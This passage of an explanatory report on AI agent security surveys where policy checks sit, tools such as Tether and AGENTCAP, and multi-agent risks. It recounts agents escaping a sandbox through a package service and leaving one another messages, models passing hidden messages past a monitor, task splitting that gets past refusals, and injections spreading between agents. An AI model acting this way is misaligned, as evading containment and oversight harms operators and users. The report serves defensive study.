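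Checks in the kernel lack context. When the assistant opens the March budget, a check in the harness receives the tool's name, its arguments and details of the session. A gateway receives the name and arguments if the request passes through it. A check in the kernel receives only the process and the path of the file it is trying to open. It has no record of which tool call the process is carrying out, and it also picks up events from unrelated programs on the machine.

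*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the terms of a policy and the place where software can enforce it. On an ordinary computer, each layer makes the decisions it has the information for. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. The kernel can't control the cookies because it doesn't distinguish them from other data. An agent has no such layers between a broad request and the low-level actions it takes.

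A check that lacks context can allow a plainly wrong action. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which gym booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A network check would have approved every call to that service. CoSAI says a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and a separate control must determine what the agent may do there.

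### Counting the actions that meet no check

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared eight places to put a check. They traced how a model's decisions take effect in real harnesses and sorted the routes into 15 classes of action. For each class and placement, they worked out whether the action would meet the check, bypass it, or run into another barrier, such as a network rule that blocks all direct connections.

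| Where the check sits | Classes always checked, out of 15 | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | None |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Contents of each request |
| Gateway for remote tools, direct connections blocked | 1 | Contents of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | 3 | Contents of each request |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
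| Harness checks plus a gateway for remote tools | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session, contents of requests |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Blocking direct connections prevents one more class of action without checking it. Whether a check covers some other classes depends on the set-up. For example, when an agent delegates work to a second agent, a harness check covers the second agent only if it shares or inherits the first agent's controls.

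Five classes of action bypass every check placed above the kernel, including operations that a tool's own code performs directly, work that the agent hands to other programs on the machine, work that runs after the tool call has ended, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Combining these checks covers no more classes, because they all miss the same five. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks, for example, only gives the policy more information about the actions it already covers.

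A kernel check misses tools whose effects stay entirely in the harness's memory, and it covers work handed to a scheduler only in some set-ups. The harness can check the in-memory tools, so the two placements complement each other. A kernel check also takes more work to deploy because it has to run on the same machine as the agent. Most existing products use only the narrower placements. Toyoda and colleagues class AgentSpec, Progent, FORGE, FIDES and CaMeL as policy engines inside the agent's process.

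These counts matter most for agents that can run arbitrary programs. Maya's original assistant could only search files, open them and send email, so it couldn't use most of the 15 routes unless its tools' own code made them available. The list may also be incomplete. The researchers compiled it with the help of two AI models and have no proof that there isn't a sixteenth route.

### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

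A control's own log cannot show which actions it missed. Guardscope therefore runs a separate sensor in the kernel and compares the sensor's record with that log. It uses a real harness but replays a fixed series of 15 actions instead of querying a model, so every run attempts the same actions. Before measuring, it tries an action that the policy must refuse and proceeds only if the control refuses it. If the control reports that it blocked an action, guardscope checks that the action left no trace in the kernel's records.

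In one set-up, the harness checked its own tool calls and Microsoft's agent gateway checked requests to remote tools. All seven tool calls in the series met a check, but the other eight actions took effect without one. Those eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct connections or read credentials.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes and tests a system that turns written rules into small programs that run inside the kernel and apply to the agent's process and everything it starts. A privileged process loads the main policy before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for its own work but can't weaken the ones it inherits. However, the rules apply only to kernel events where ActPlane has attached a hook, a point at which the kernel pauses to run ActPlane's code.

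ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action because no hook covered them. A check in the kernel could in principle have covered all eight, so a product's position limits what it can check but doesn't guarantee that it will check all of it. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention trying.

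All seven actions that ActPlane checked were among the eight that the harness and gateway had missed. Running all three controls together should therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Blocking direct connections, which worked in other runs, should have prevented the last one. The researchers recommend combining layers in this way but did not test this combination.

The 15 replayed actions came from only four of the 15 classes. The experiments included only one of the five classes that escape every check above the kernel, and the finding for the other four rests on analysis of the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a point where a policy could apply, whether or not the control made the right decision. A badly written policy could therefore allow a harmful action every time.

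### Running a command in a disposable copy

A kernel check would be more useful if it could recover some of the missing meaning. In Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities try to do this for agents that use a command line. A monitor can't reliably work out what a command will do from its text, especially if the command runs a script. But if the monitor runs the command to find out, the harm may be done before it can intervene. Tether's solution is to run the command where its effects are not yet permanent:

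1. Tether puts a temporary layer over the computer's file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's requests to the kernel and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
3. It translates these records into a vocabulary of 11 actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". For example, if a process reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats this as a copy.
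4. It checks the actions against a policy, using labels that record how sensitive each file is.
5. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether can't hold a network request until the command finishes, because the command may need the reply. It therefore decides whether to forward the request based on what the command has done so far.

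In the paper's main example, a company has a sensitive inventory of its servers. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload a harmless status report to an outside site, but it must not upload the inventory. The agent proposes three commands in turn.

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
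| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that checked only the text of each command would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether allows the first because the report is still public. It allows the copy because the file stays on the company's machine, but the report then takes on the inventory's label. The policy permits uploads of public files only, so Tether refuses the third command.

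The same rule works if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, because the label moves with every copy. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon policy language that searches a log of past events. A Dogwood rule that detects one copy followed by an upload misses two copies followed by an upload, so that case needs a second rule. A broader rule could ban uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless report copied from a public template.

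Tether labels files and the agent's context separately. When the agent copies the inventory, Tether labels the new file as sensitive but not the agent's context, because the model never reads the contents. If a command prints the inventory on the screen, the model reads it, so Tether labels the context as sensitive too. Keeping the two apart slows the spread of labels that makes information flow control so restrictive.

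Some of the translation is guesswork, and Tether errs on the side of caution. If a script reads one file and then writes an unrelated sentence to another, Tether assumes that information passed from the first to the second, because the kernel's records show both events but not what the script did with the data in between.

### How well Tether works

The researchers tested Tether by replaying recordings of coding agents inside it, one command at a time. The recordings came from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software running on several connected services. In some recordings the agent does only its assigned task, and in others it also pursues a harmful side task.

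Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks, 199 on the first benchmark and 145 on the second. It also wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs on the first (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on the second (5.0%). In 50 of these 74 cases, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted a site that the task did not mention. A user might well want to be consulted in those 57 cases. The other 17 mostly reflect a limit of the method. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including secret ones, and Tether has to treat the agent as having learned their contents.

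Sistla and colleagues also ran the same recordings through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands. With its default rules, the reviewer caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy to read, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether's overall 4.7%, but it caught 89.2% of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it saw only the command. The comparison favours Tether, since it includes only runs whose effects Tether can model.

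The perfect detection rate may also partly reflect how the researchers developed the policy. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tried them on benchmark recordings and checked them against a list of safety requirements. The model then revised the rules until they met every requirement without blocking too much ordinary work. The researchers did not use information about the side tasks when they set the labels for each task, but a policy refined on these recordings may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The recordings were also fixed, so the agents could not respond to a refusal by trying something else.

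In a smaller test that did allow this, the researchers told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether, and gave it ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. The attack success rate fell from 40% against an early version to zero over three versions, as the researchers fixed gaps in how Tether traced file operations. This test also excluded anything out of scope.

A run was in scope only if all its commands ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether could model. Among the other replayable runs, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. For example, an agent might put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit. No rule about data flows would catch this, because the copying and uploading would look normal. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block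 them or ask the user, but it can't yet follow what happens inside them. Blocking them all would also stop many legitimate tasks.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a rate of 4.7% would mean that about 47 harmless runs were blocked for every attack stopped. The prototype also slows commands considerably, and it can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated sites in the tests.

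### Can a capable agent break out anyway?

Tether's guarantees assume that the kernel and the sandbox work correctly, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on either. Some security researchers think this assumption is becoming unsafe. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that doing so "won't work". He quotes a test published by the security company Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded so often that the tester judged that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Such a machine has too many parts that an agent can attack, and even a display adds more.

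The damage an agent can do is also growing. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a year earlier the company would have flatly refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude that access because doing so made its developers more productive. Better training had made failures less likely, but each one could do more harm.

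The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of agents getting past their restrictions. OpenAI had cut off internet access from the sandboxes for its cybersecurity evaluations, but it let the agents download software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws that let them send their own requests through the service. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate many of the runs.

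*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure of complete mediation. OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but not everything the package service could do on an agent's behalf. The paper finds two other familiar faults: shared storage let information flow between runs that should have been separate, and access intended for downloading packages allowed far more. On this view, the incident shows that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely, not that containment is impossible.

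This reply is convincing about the design. If the service had been able to contact only an approved list of package sources, or if each run had used its own copy, the agents would have had much less to exploit. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, and the agents had regained internet access by July 8, the day OpenAI says it finished the rebuild.

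The agents' isolation depended on the package service, so the service was in effect part of the trusted computing base. It was also a large, general-purpose product, whereas Anderson's 1972 report required a monitor small enough to test completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on such services, and that nobody has solved how to adjust an agent's permissions safely as its needs change during a task.

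The paper also argues that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour, because people can read them, check them against a specification and tighten them without undoing earlier restrictions. Tether's small attack test illustrates this, since each successful attack exposed a particular gap that the researchers could close. It also illustrates the objection, because the designers did not know about the gaps in the early version until an agent found them. Tightening a policy preserves earlier restrictions only if the enforcement is sound, and a capable agent would attack the enforcement.

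OpenAI has responded by adding barriers so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet, and it continuously uses its own models to attack those barriers. It also relies more on monitoring. The monitors that check its models' written reasoning were not running during these evaluations, but OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Alerts only help if someone acts on them, though, and one OpenAI team had already noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance.

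Controls on the model would also have helped. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The problem continues. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) points to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

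These cases are strong evidence against relying on a single sandbox for an agent that can find new software flaws, particularly one with a command line and a shared service to attack. They are weaker evidence about agents with less access. Maya's original assistant can send only three kinds of request, and software can reject any without the expected form. The assistant could still exploit a flaw in one of the tools that handle these requests, but its developers have far less code to get right than OpenAI did.

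## Why can a group of secure agents be insecure?

Suppose Maya's company runs several agents, each confined as tightly as her three-tool assistant. A payroll agent is allowed to tell colleagues any team's average salary, but never one person's pay. In March, it reports that the five members of the design team earn an average of $60,000. Raj then leaves, a staff-directory agent announces his departure, and in April the payroll agent reports an average of $57,500 for the remaining four. An agent writing a staffing summary can now work out Raj's pay. If nobody else's salary has changed, the team's total fell from 5 × $60,000 = $300,000 to 4 × $57,500 = $230,000, so Raj earned $70,000.

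Every agent followed its policy, and nobody attacked the system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in such groups non-compositional, meaning the whole can be unsafe even if every part is safe. They warn that private data can leak in normal operation when one agent summarises it and an agent with less access reconstructs it from the summary. A monitor that tracks data across agents could detect the connection, but only if the averages were still labelled as payroll data. The company in effect removed that label when it allowed the payroll agent to share averages.

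An attacker can also divide a task on purpose. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues split harmful programming tasks between two models. Claude 3 Opus was more capable but refused harmful requests, while Llama 2 was willing to comply with its safeguards bypassed. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they produced it 43% of the time.

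### How dividing the work changes what agents refuse

Developers divide tasks in a similar way whenever they give agents separate roles. Suppose someone tells a group of browser agents to impersonate Tom and ask his bank to change his address. A coordinator might have one agent open the bank's contact page, another type a short message, and another click "Send". An agent given the whole task would probably refuse, but an agent told only to click a button has little reason to refuse.

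*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on harmful tasks from three existing benchmarks, with 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 that involved writing code and 44 on a desktop computer. It compared 13 configurations, varying the agents' roles, communication pattern and memory while keeping the tasks and scoring the same. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each of several configurations completed with GPT-4o. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk to one another directly, without a coordinator.

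| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator hands a detailed plan to one executor | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator takes back control after each action by one executor | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
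| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On the browser tasks, replacing one agent with a coordinator and four specialists raised the completion rate from 10% to 31% and cut the share of tasks refused at the planning stage from 75% to 45%. When the coordinator worked with a single executor and reviewed the situation after every action, the completion rate was only 3%. Most of the gap between 31% and 3% seems to come from having one executor instead of several specialists, because the completion rate was only 5% when the coordinator gave the single executor its whole plan at once. With 100 tasks, the difference between the 10% for one agent and the 3% for a coordinator that reviewed every action may be partly chance.

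The same step-by-step review did not help on the code tasks, where the completion rate was 25.0%, compared with 9.4% for one agent. The chain, whose agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order, did worst. Hagag and colleagues suggest that its later agents mistook the harmful request for an ordinary specification. They also suggest that mesh agents refused more browser tasks because each one could see the whole goal. But the mesh completed about twice as many harmful code tasks as one agent did, and no design was safest in all three environments.

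Giving agents a full shared record of what the others had done didn't reliably help either. In six comparisons with private memory, the shared record raised the completion rate in four, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one, and most of the changes were small.

The four specialists completed 97.6% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 92.9% for one agent, so a company that tested only for usefulness would have picked the riskier design.

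A better-trained model made much more difference than any arrangement of agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the code tasks in any configuration. It completed more of the harmful desktop tasks, with five (11.4%) when working alone, seven (15.9%) with a coordinator and one executor, and three (6.8%) with four specialists. These counts are too small to rank the designs. Working alone, GPT-5.4 completed more of the harmful desktop tasks than GPT-4o did, perhaps partly because it was better at using a desktop. It completed 42% of a separate set of ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

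Weaker models did much worse when the work was divided. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's rate on browser tasks rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's rose from 27% to 42%. This matters for companies that save money by giving simpler roles to cheaper models.

The study covered only malicious users and tested no policy checks. A rule against sending attachments to outside addresses works just as well after a coordinator has split up the task, because it doesn't require any agent to understand the task's purpose. It would not stop the message to Tom's bank, though, because every action involved is ordinary. In a summary of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the researchers write that they can't fully explain why the effects differ so much between environments, and that they have not ruled out a design that is safe everywhere. For now, they advise developers to test each system in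 its own setting. *ORBIT* (2026) presents a framework for such tests.

### How a bad instruction spreads

Agents in a group must also rely on one another's messages, since rechecking everything would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Errors can therefore build up even without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

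Instructions can travel along the same routes. In an example from *From Thinker to Society* (2026), an email assistant reads an injection and forwards it to a calendar agent. If every affected agent passes the text to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round, growing from one to just over a million (2²⁰) after 20 rounds. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image could spread to a million agents at roughly this pace.

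*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied how instructions spread in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent managed the project, one operated the robot, and five had research roles. Once work was under way, the experimenters sent one of the research agents a message designed to make the laboratory mix chemicals that would explode. They didn't send it to the robot's operator because the operator was likely to obey without passing the message on. In some runs, the agent that received the message told the others to drop their work for an urgent new task, and the instruction reached the operator through several other agents. Across five OpenAI models, the newest from August 2024, 23.3% of runs without a defence ended in an explosion.

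Shared memory can also carry a hostile instruction into later tasks, even when a team of agents saves only its successful runs. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a team that saves full records of the tasks it has solved correctly and reads them before starting new ones. A malicious member solves its task correctly but plants a passage in its answer. The team keeps the record because the answer was right, and later agents read the passage as part of a proven success.

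### The cost of making agents wary

Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence in the laboratory. One was a safety instruction in each agent's prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a suspicious request and refusing it. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused suspicious requests, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop them from spreading. The requests in the false memories, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address, were different from those in the test.

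The active vaccine worked best, reducing explosions from 23.3% of runs to 10.0%. The safety instructions reduced them to between 12% and 13%, and the passive vaccine reduced them to 16.7%. With GPT-4o mini, half of the undefended runs ended in an explosion, and the passive vaccine made no difference. The active vaccine cut that rate to 13.9%, so warning the others can protect a group even when some of its members are easy to fool.

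Wary agents may also turn away legitimate requests. To measure this, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions partway through laboratory conversations. The defences tended to make agents less cooperative, and Peigné and colleagues named this loss of cooperation the "multi-agent security tax". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term more broadly for the efficiency and performance that a group loses to stronger coordination controls and monitoring.

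Peigné and colleagues describe the trade-off as potential, and they observed it in some of the models they tested. They tested one agent's response to one odd request, and a long project might have drawbacks that didn't show up in that test. For example, agents that keep warning one another about false alarms could waste a lot of time.

### Choosing among several answers

Making agents wary of instructions does little against a false result, because a result may contain no instructions. In tests of Kaer, the planner that restricts what failed agents may report, most successful attacks used false results. But unlike a single agent, a group can defend itself by asking several agents the same question and comparing their answers.

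*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, which picks the answer that is most similar to enough of the others. Suppose a coordinator asks five agents when a supplier's contract ends. SecMAS turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of answers, which is close to 1 when the two mean similar things.

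If there are *m* agents and at most *f* are malicious, SecMAS scores an answer by adding its *m* − *f* − 2 highest similarities to other answers. With five agents and at most one malicious, it adds the two highest. The similarities below are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Two highest similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "It ends on 31 March 2027." | 0.95 with B, 0.90 with C | 1.85 |
| B: "The contract ends on 31 March 2027." | 0.95 with A, 0.88 with C | 1.83 |
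| C: "It ends at the end of March 2027." | 0.90 with A, 0.88 with B | 1.78 |
| D: "It runs until spring 2027." | 0.80 with C, 0.75 with A | 1.55 |
| E: "It has expired, so pay the renewal fee today." | 0.45 with D, 0.42 with B | 0.87 |

SecMAS chooses answer A. Answer E loses because no other agent agrees with it, however persuasive its wording. Answer D is vague but honest, and its low similarity to E doesn't lower its score, which leaves out the two least similar answers.

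The rule comes with a guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − *ε* to the correct answer, the chosen answer has a similarity of more than 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

With five agents, one of them malicious, *C* is 3. If the honest answers all have a similarity above 0.98, the chosen answer's similarity is sure to be above 1 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.82. That rules out wild answers but maybe not small, important errors, since "13 March" and "31 March" could have very similar embeddings.

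Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each subtask went to a group of ten agents, and in one group two of the ten were malicious. The attackers repeatedly refined their answers against a copy of the system. Against other ways of combining answers, such as having a model summarise them, they succeeded in up to 100% of cases. They almost never succeeded against SecMAS, even when they knew its rule for combining answers and had seen the honest answers. SecMAS did not noticeably reduce the quality of the results when there was no attack. The targeted attacks aimed for answers very different from the truth, so the results are weaker evidence about small changes such as a swapped digit.

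SecMAS assumes that most of the agents in a group are honest and that honest agents usually answer correctly. Suppose three of the five agents read an outdated copy of the contract and all reply "31 March 2026". Each of these answers matches the other two perfectly and scores 2.00, so SecMAS chooses the wrong date even though no agent lied. An injection in a document that all five agents read could have the same effect, and the attacker would need to control only that document rather than most of the agents.

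Five copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a model chosen at random from six, and found that attacks became less effective as the variety of models increased. They acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when the quality of honest answers varies widely. The developer must also choose a high enough value for *f*. When the researchers set it to one but two agents were malicious, SecMAS became vulnerable. They suggest setting *f* to *m*/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten, and found that larger values barely affected quality. The main drawback is probably having to run ten agents when one might be enough.

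### Limits that hold whatever the agents say

SecMAS and wary agents both act on the messages agents send each other, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that messages always reveal harmful coordination. In one experiment they cite, language models passed hidden information to each other while an equally capable model monitored them, and larger models were better at it.

The strongest form of this claim is still partly theoretical. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues leave its formal treatment to later work and describe the threats as possible but not yet widely seen. But coordination doesn't have to be perfectly hidden to get past human reviewers. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face and AISI incidents, people could find the messages that agents left one another, but at OpenAI finding them did not prevent the break-in.

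A system could rewrite every message to destroy anything hidden in it, but this can make the agents much worse at their work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test on ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. Without rewriting, the group fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to build simple games and similar programs. It succeeded in four with one method of rewriting and three with another, and some hidden communication was still possible.

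Agents can also cause harm together without exchanging messages, by reacting to the same environment. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, though they did not cause it. The programs affected one another through prices, so reading messages between them would not have helped.

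Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend limits on permissions and shared resources, which can work even if nobody detects that agents are coordinating. Suppose Maya's company has 50 agents that may each pay out $1,000 a day. Every payment can pass its check, yet together the agents can send $50,000 a day. If the company also caps the shared account at $5,000 a day, the agents can't exceed that total, however they coordinate. Similarly, if separate test runs don't share storage, agents can't use it to leave notes for agents in other runs.

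These limits cap the losses but don't prevent them, so the 50 agents could still lose $5,000 every day until someone noticed. A shared limit also lets one faulty or malicious agent use up the whole allowance and block the other agents' payments. The company could give each agent a smaller allowance within the total, but an agent with an unusually large bill would then have to ask for more.

Raj's salary is harder to protect with a limit of this kind. The payroll database could use a technique called differential privacy, adding a random error to every average and restricting how many it releases. This would limit how much any combination of the answers reveals about one person, whichever agents asked and however they pooled what they learned. But for a team of five, the error would have to be so large that the average would be nearly useless. The company might do better to release averages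 only for much larger groups, where a smaller error is enough to hide one person's pay.

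## How can one agent delegate work without passing on too much authority?

Suppose Maya's company has a bookkeeping agent that can read every financial record, including salaries. An intern who is allowed to see only supplier invoices asks the agent what the company paid each employee last quarter. If the agent uses its own access to answer, the intern learns everyone's pay. The file server can't prevent this because the agent is allowed to read salaries and its request doesn't identify the intern.

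An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write in the directory holding the company's billing records. A user told it to put its debugging output in the billing file, and it overwrote the bills.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a permission sent with the request. If the intern's question came with permission to read only invoices, and the agent had to use that permission to answer, the file server would not release the salaries.

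### Shared credentials and separate identities

Agents create the same problem for one another when they share a credential, the data that software presents to prove its identity or permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the main agent gets one broad bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. A sub-agent that only needs to read an invoice can then also pay suppliers. An injection in the invoice could exploit all of that authority, and a thief who copied the token could use it from another computer.

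The first step is to give each agent its own identity. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, set out best practices for this in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The document is still a draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft requires every agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent can sign its requests with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. A thief who copies the credential but not the private key can't sign new requests.

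The draft calls static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs use, an "antipattern" because they don't identify who is using them and are hard to replace. It also forbids giving the model any credentials, since a prompt injection could make the model reveal them. The harness can instead add the credential after the model has written its tool call.

The file server needs to check what this particular request is allowed to do, as well as which agent sent it. An identity check alone would not have stopped the intern, because the bookkeeping agent would have passed it and still read the salaries.

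### Tokens that can only get narrower

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that requires a capability token for every tool call. The token is a signed permission that specifies the agent, action, resource, declared purpose, session, expiry time and call budget. A policy engine issues the token, and a gateway in front of the tools checks its signature, the agent's identity and the remaining budget. The gateway also checks that the token covers the requested action and has not expired or been revoked.

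In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's request.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between agents of their types. Let the parent token have action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, which limits how many more times agents can pass the permission on. The child token, marked with primes, must satisfy all five conditions:

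*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to check last quarter's invoices. The assistant delegates the task to an audit agent, which has a reading agent open the files. Every token below permits reading the invoice folder.

| Token for | Calls | Expires | Remaining depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's assistant | 10 | 10:10 | 2 | Policy engine issues it |
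| Audit agent | 6 | 10:08 | 1 | Accepted |
| Reading agent, first request | 8 | 10:05 | 0 | Refused, because 8 > 6 |
| Reading agent, second request | 4 | 10:05 | 0 | Accepted |

The first request for a reading agent token fails because it asks for more than the audit agent's own six calls, even though Maya's assistant has ten. The reading agent can't delegate any further because a child token would need a depth below zero. If an invoice contains an injected instruction to open the payroll folder, the reading agent can't follow it because its token doesn't cover that folder.

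Each agent signs the token it delegates. When the reading agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the original. It checks that each signature is valid, that each delegated token narrows the authority of the token it came from, and that nobody has revoked any of them. It then checks that the policy engine signed the original. Repeating these checks for every call avoids the risk that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembering an earlier approval.

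The conditions leave two gaps. They keep the resource the same at every step, so an assistant with access to the invoice folder can't delegate access to just one file in it. To do that, it would need a separate, narrower token from the policy engine. The conditions also compare each child only with its parent, so they would let an agent with a budget of six calls delegate six calls to each of two sub-agents. To enforce a total, the gateway would also have to count calls across the whole group.

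AGENTCAP also reduces an agent's authority after repeated refusals or other suspicious results. Each agent has a trust score *t*, which starts at 0.8. Each suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second and all its permissions after the third. A normal result raises the score by only 0.01(1 − *t*).

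Recovery is therefore slow. In the banking example, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so with these settings one refusal would stop it from making payments until it had produced 79 normal results. That is a heavy penalty if the refusal came from a badly written rule.

### How well AGENTCAP works

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the latter with 1,054 attacked cases. The table shows results without AGENTCAP first, then with it.

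| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there were no attacks, AGENTCAP lowered task success by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o with AGENTCAP either aimed only to change the agent's reply, which involves no tool call, or exploited arguments and data fields that the policy did not protect. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning switched off, which may partly explain why so many attacks on it succeeded without AGENTCAP.

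With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AGENTCAP stopped about as many attacks as Progent, which has a language model write each task's permissions, and completed more tasks under attack (74.9% compared with 59.6%). But the researchers wrote AGENTCAP's policies themselves, using the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks. Fixing the policies before the test runs was fair, but a company can't expect to know its users' requests so completely in advance. The researchers also ran each condition only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

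These benchmarks test single agents, so they don't measure delegation. The evidence for delegation comes from scenarios that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed, in which AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Nine attempts by the system's own designers can confirm that the code applies the rules, but they are weak evidence that an attacker couldn't get around those rules.

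Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median time was 67 microseconds to issue a token, 80 to check one, and 151 for a chain with three levels of delegation.

### Gaps in existing frameworks, and a broker to fill them

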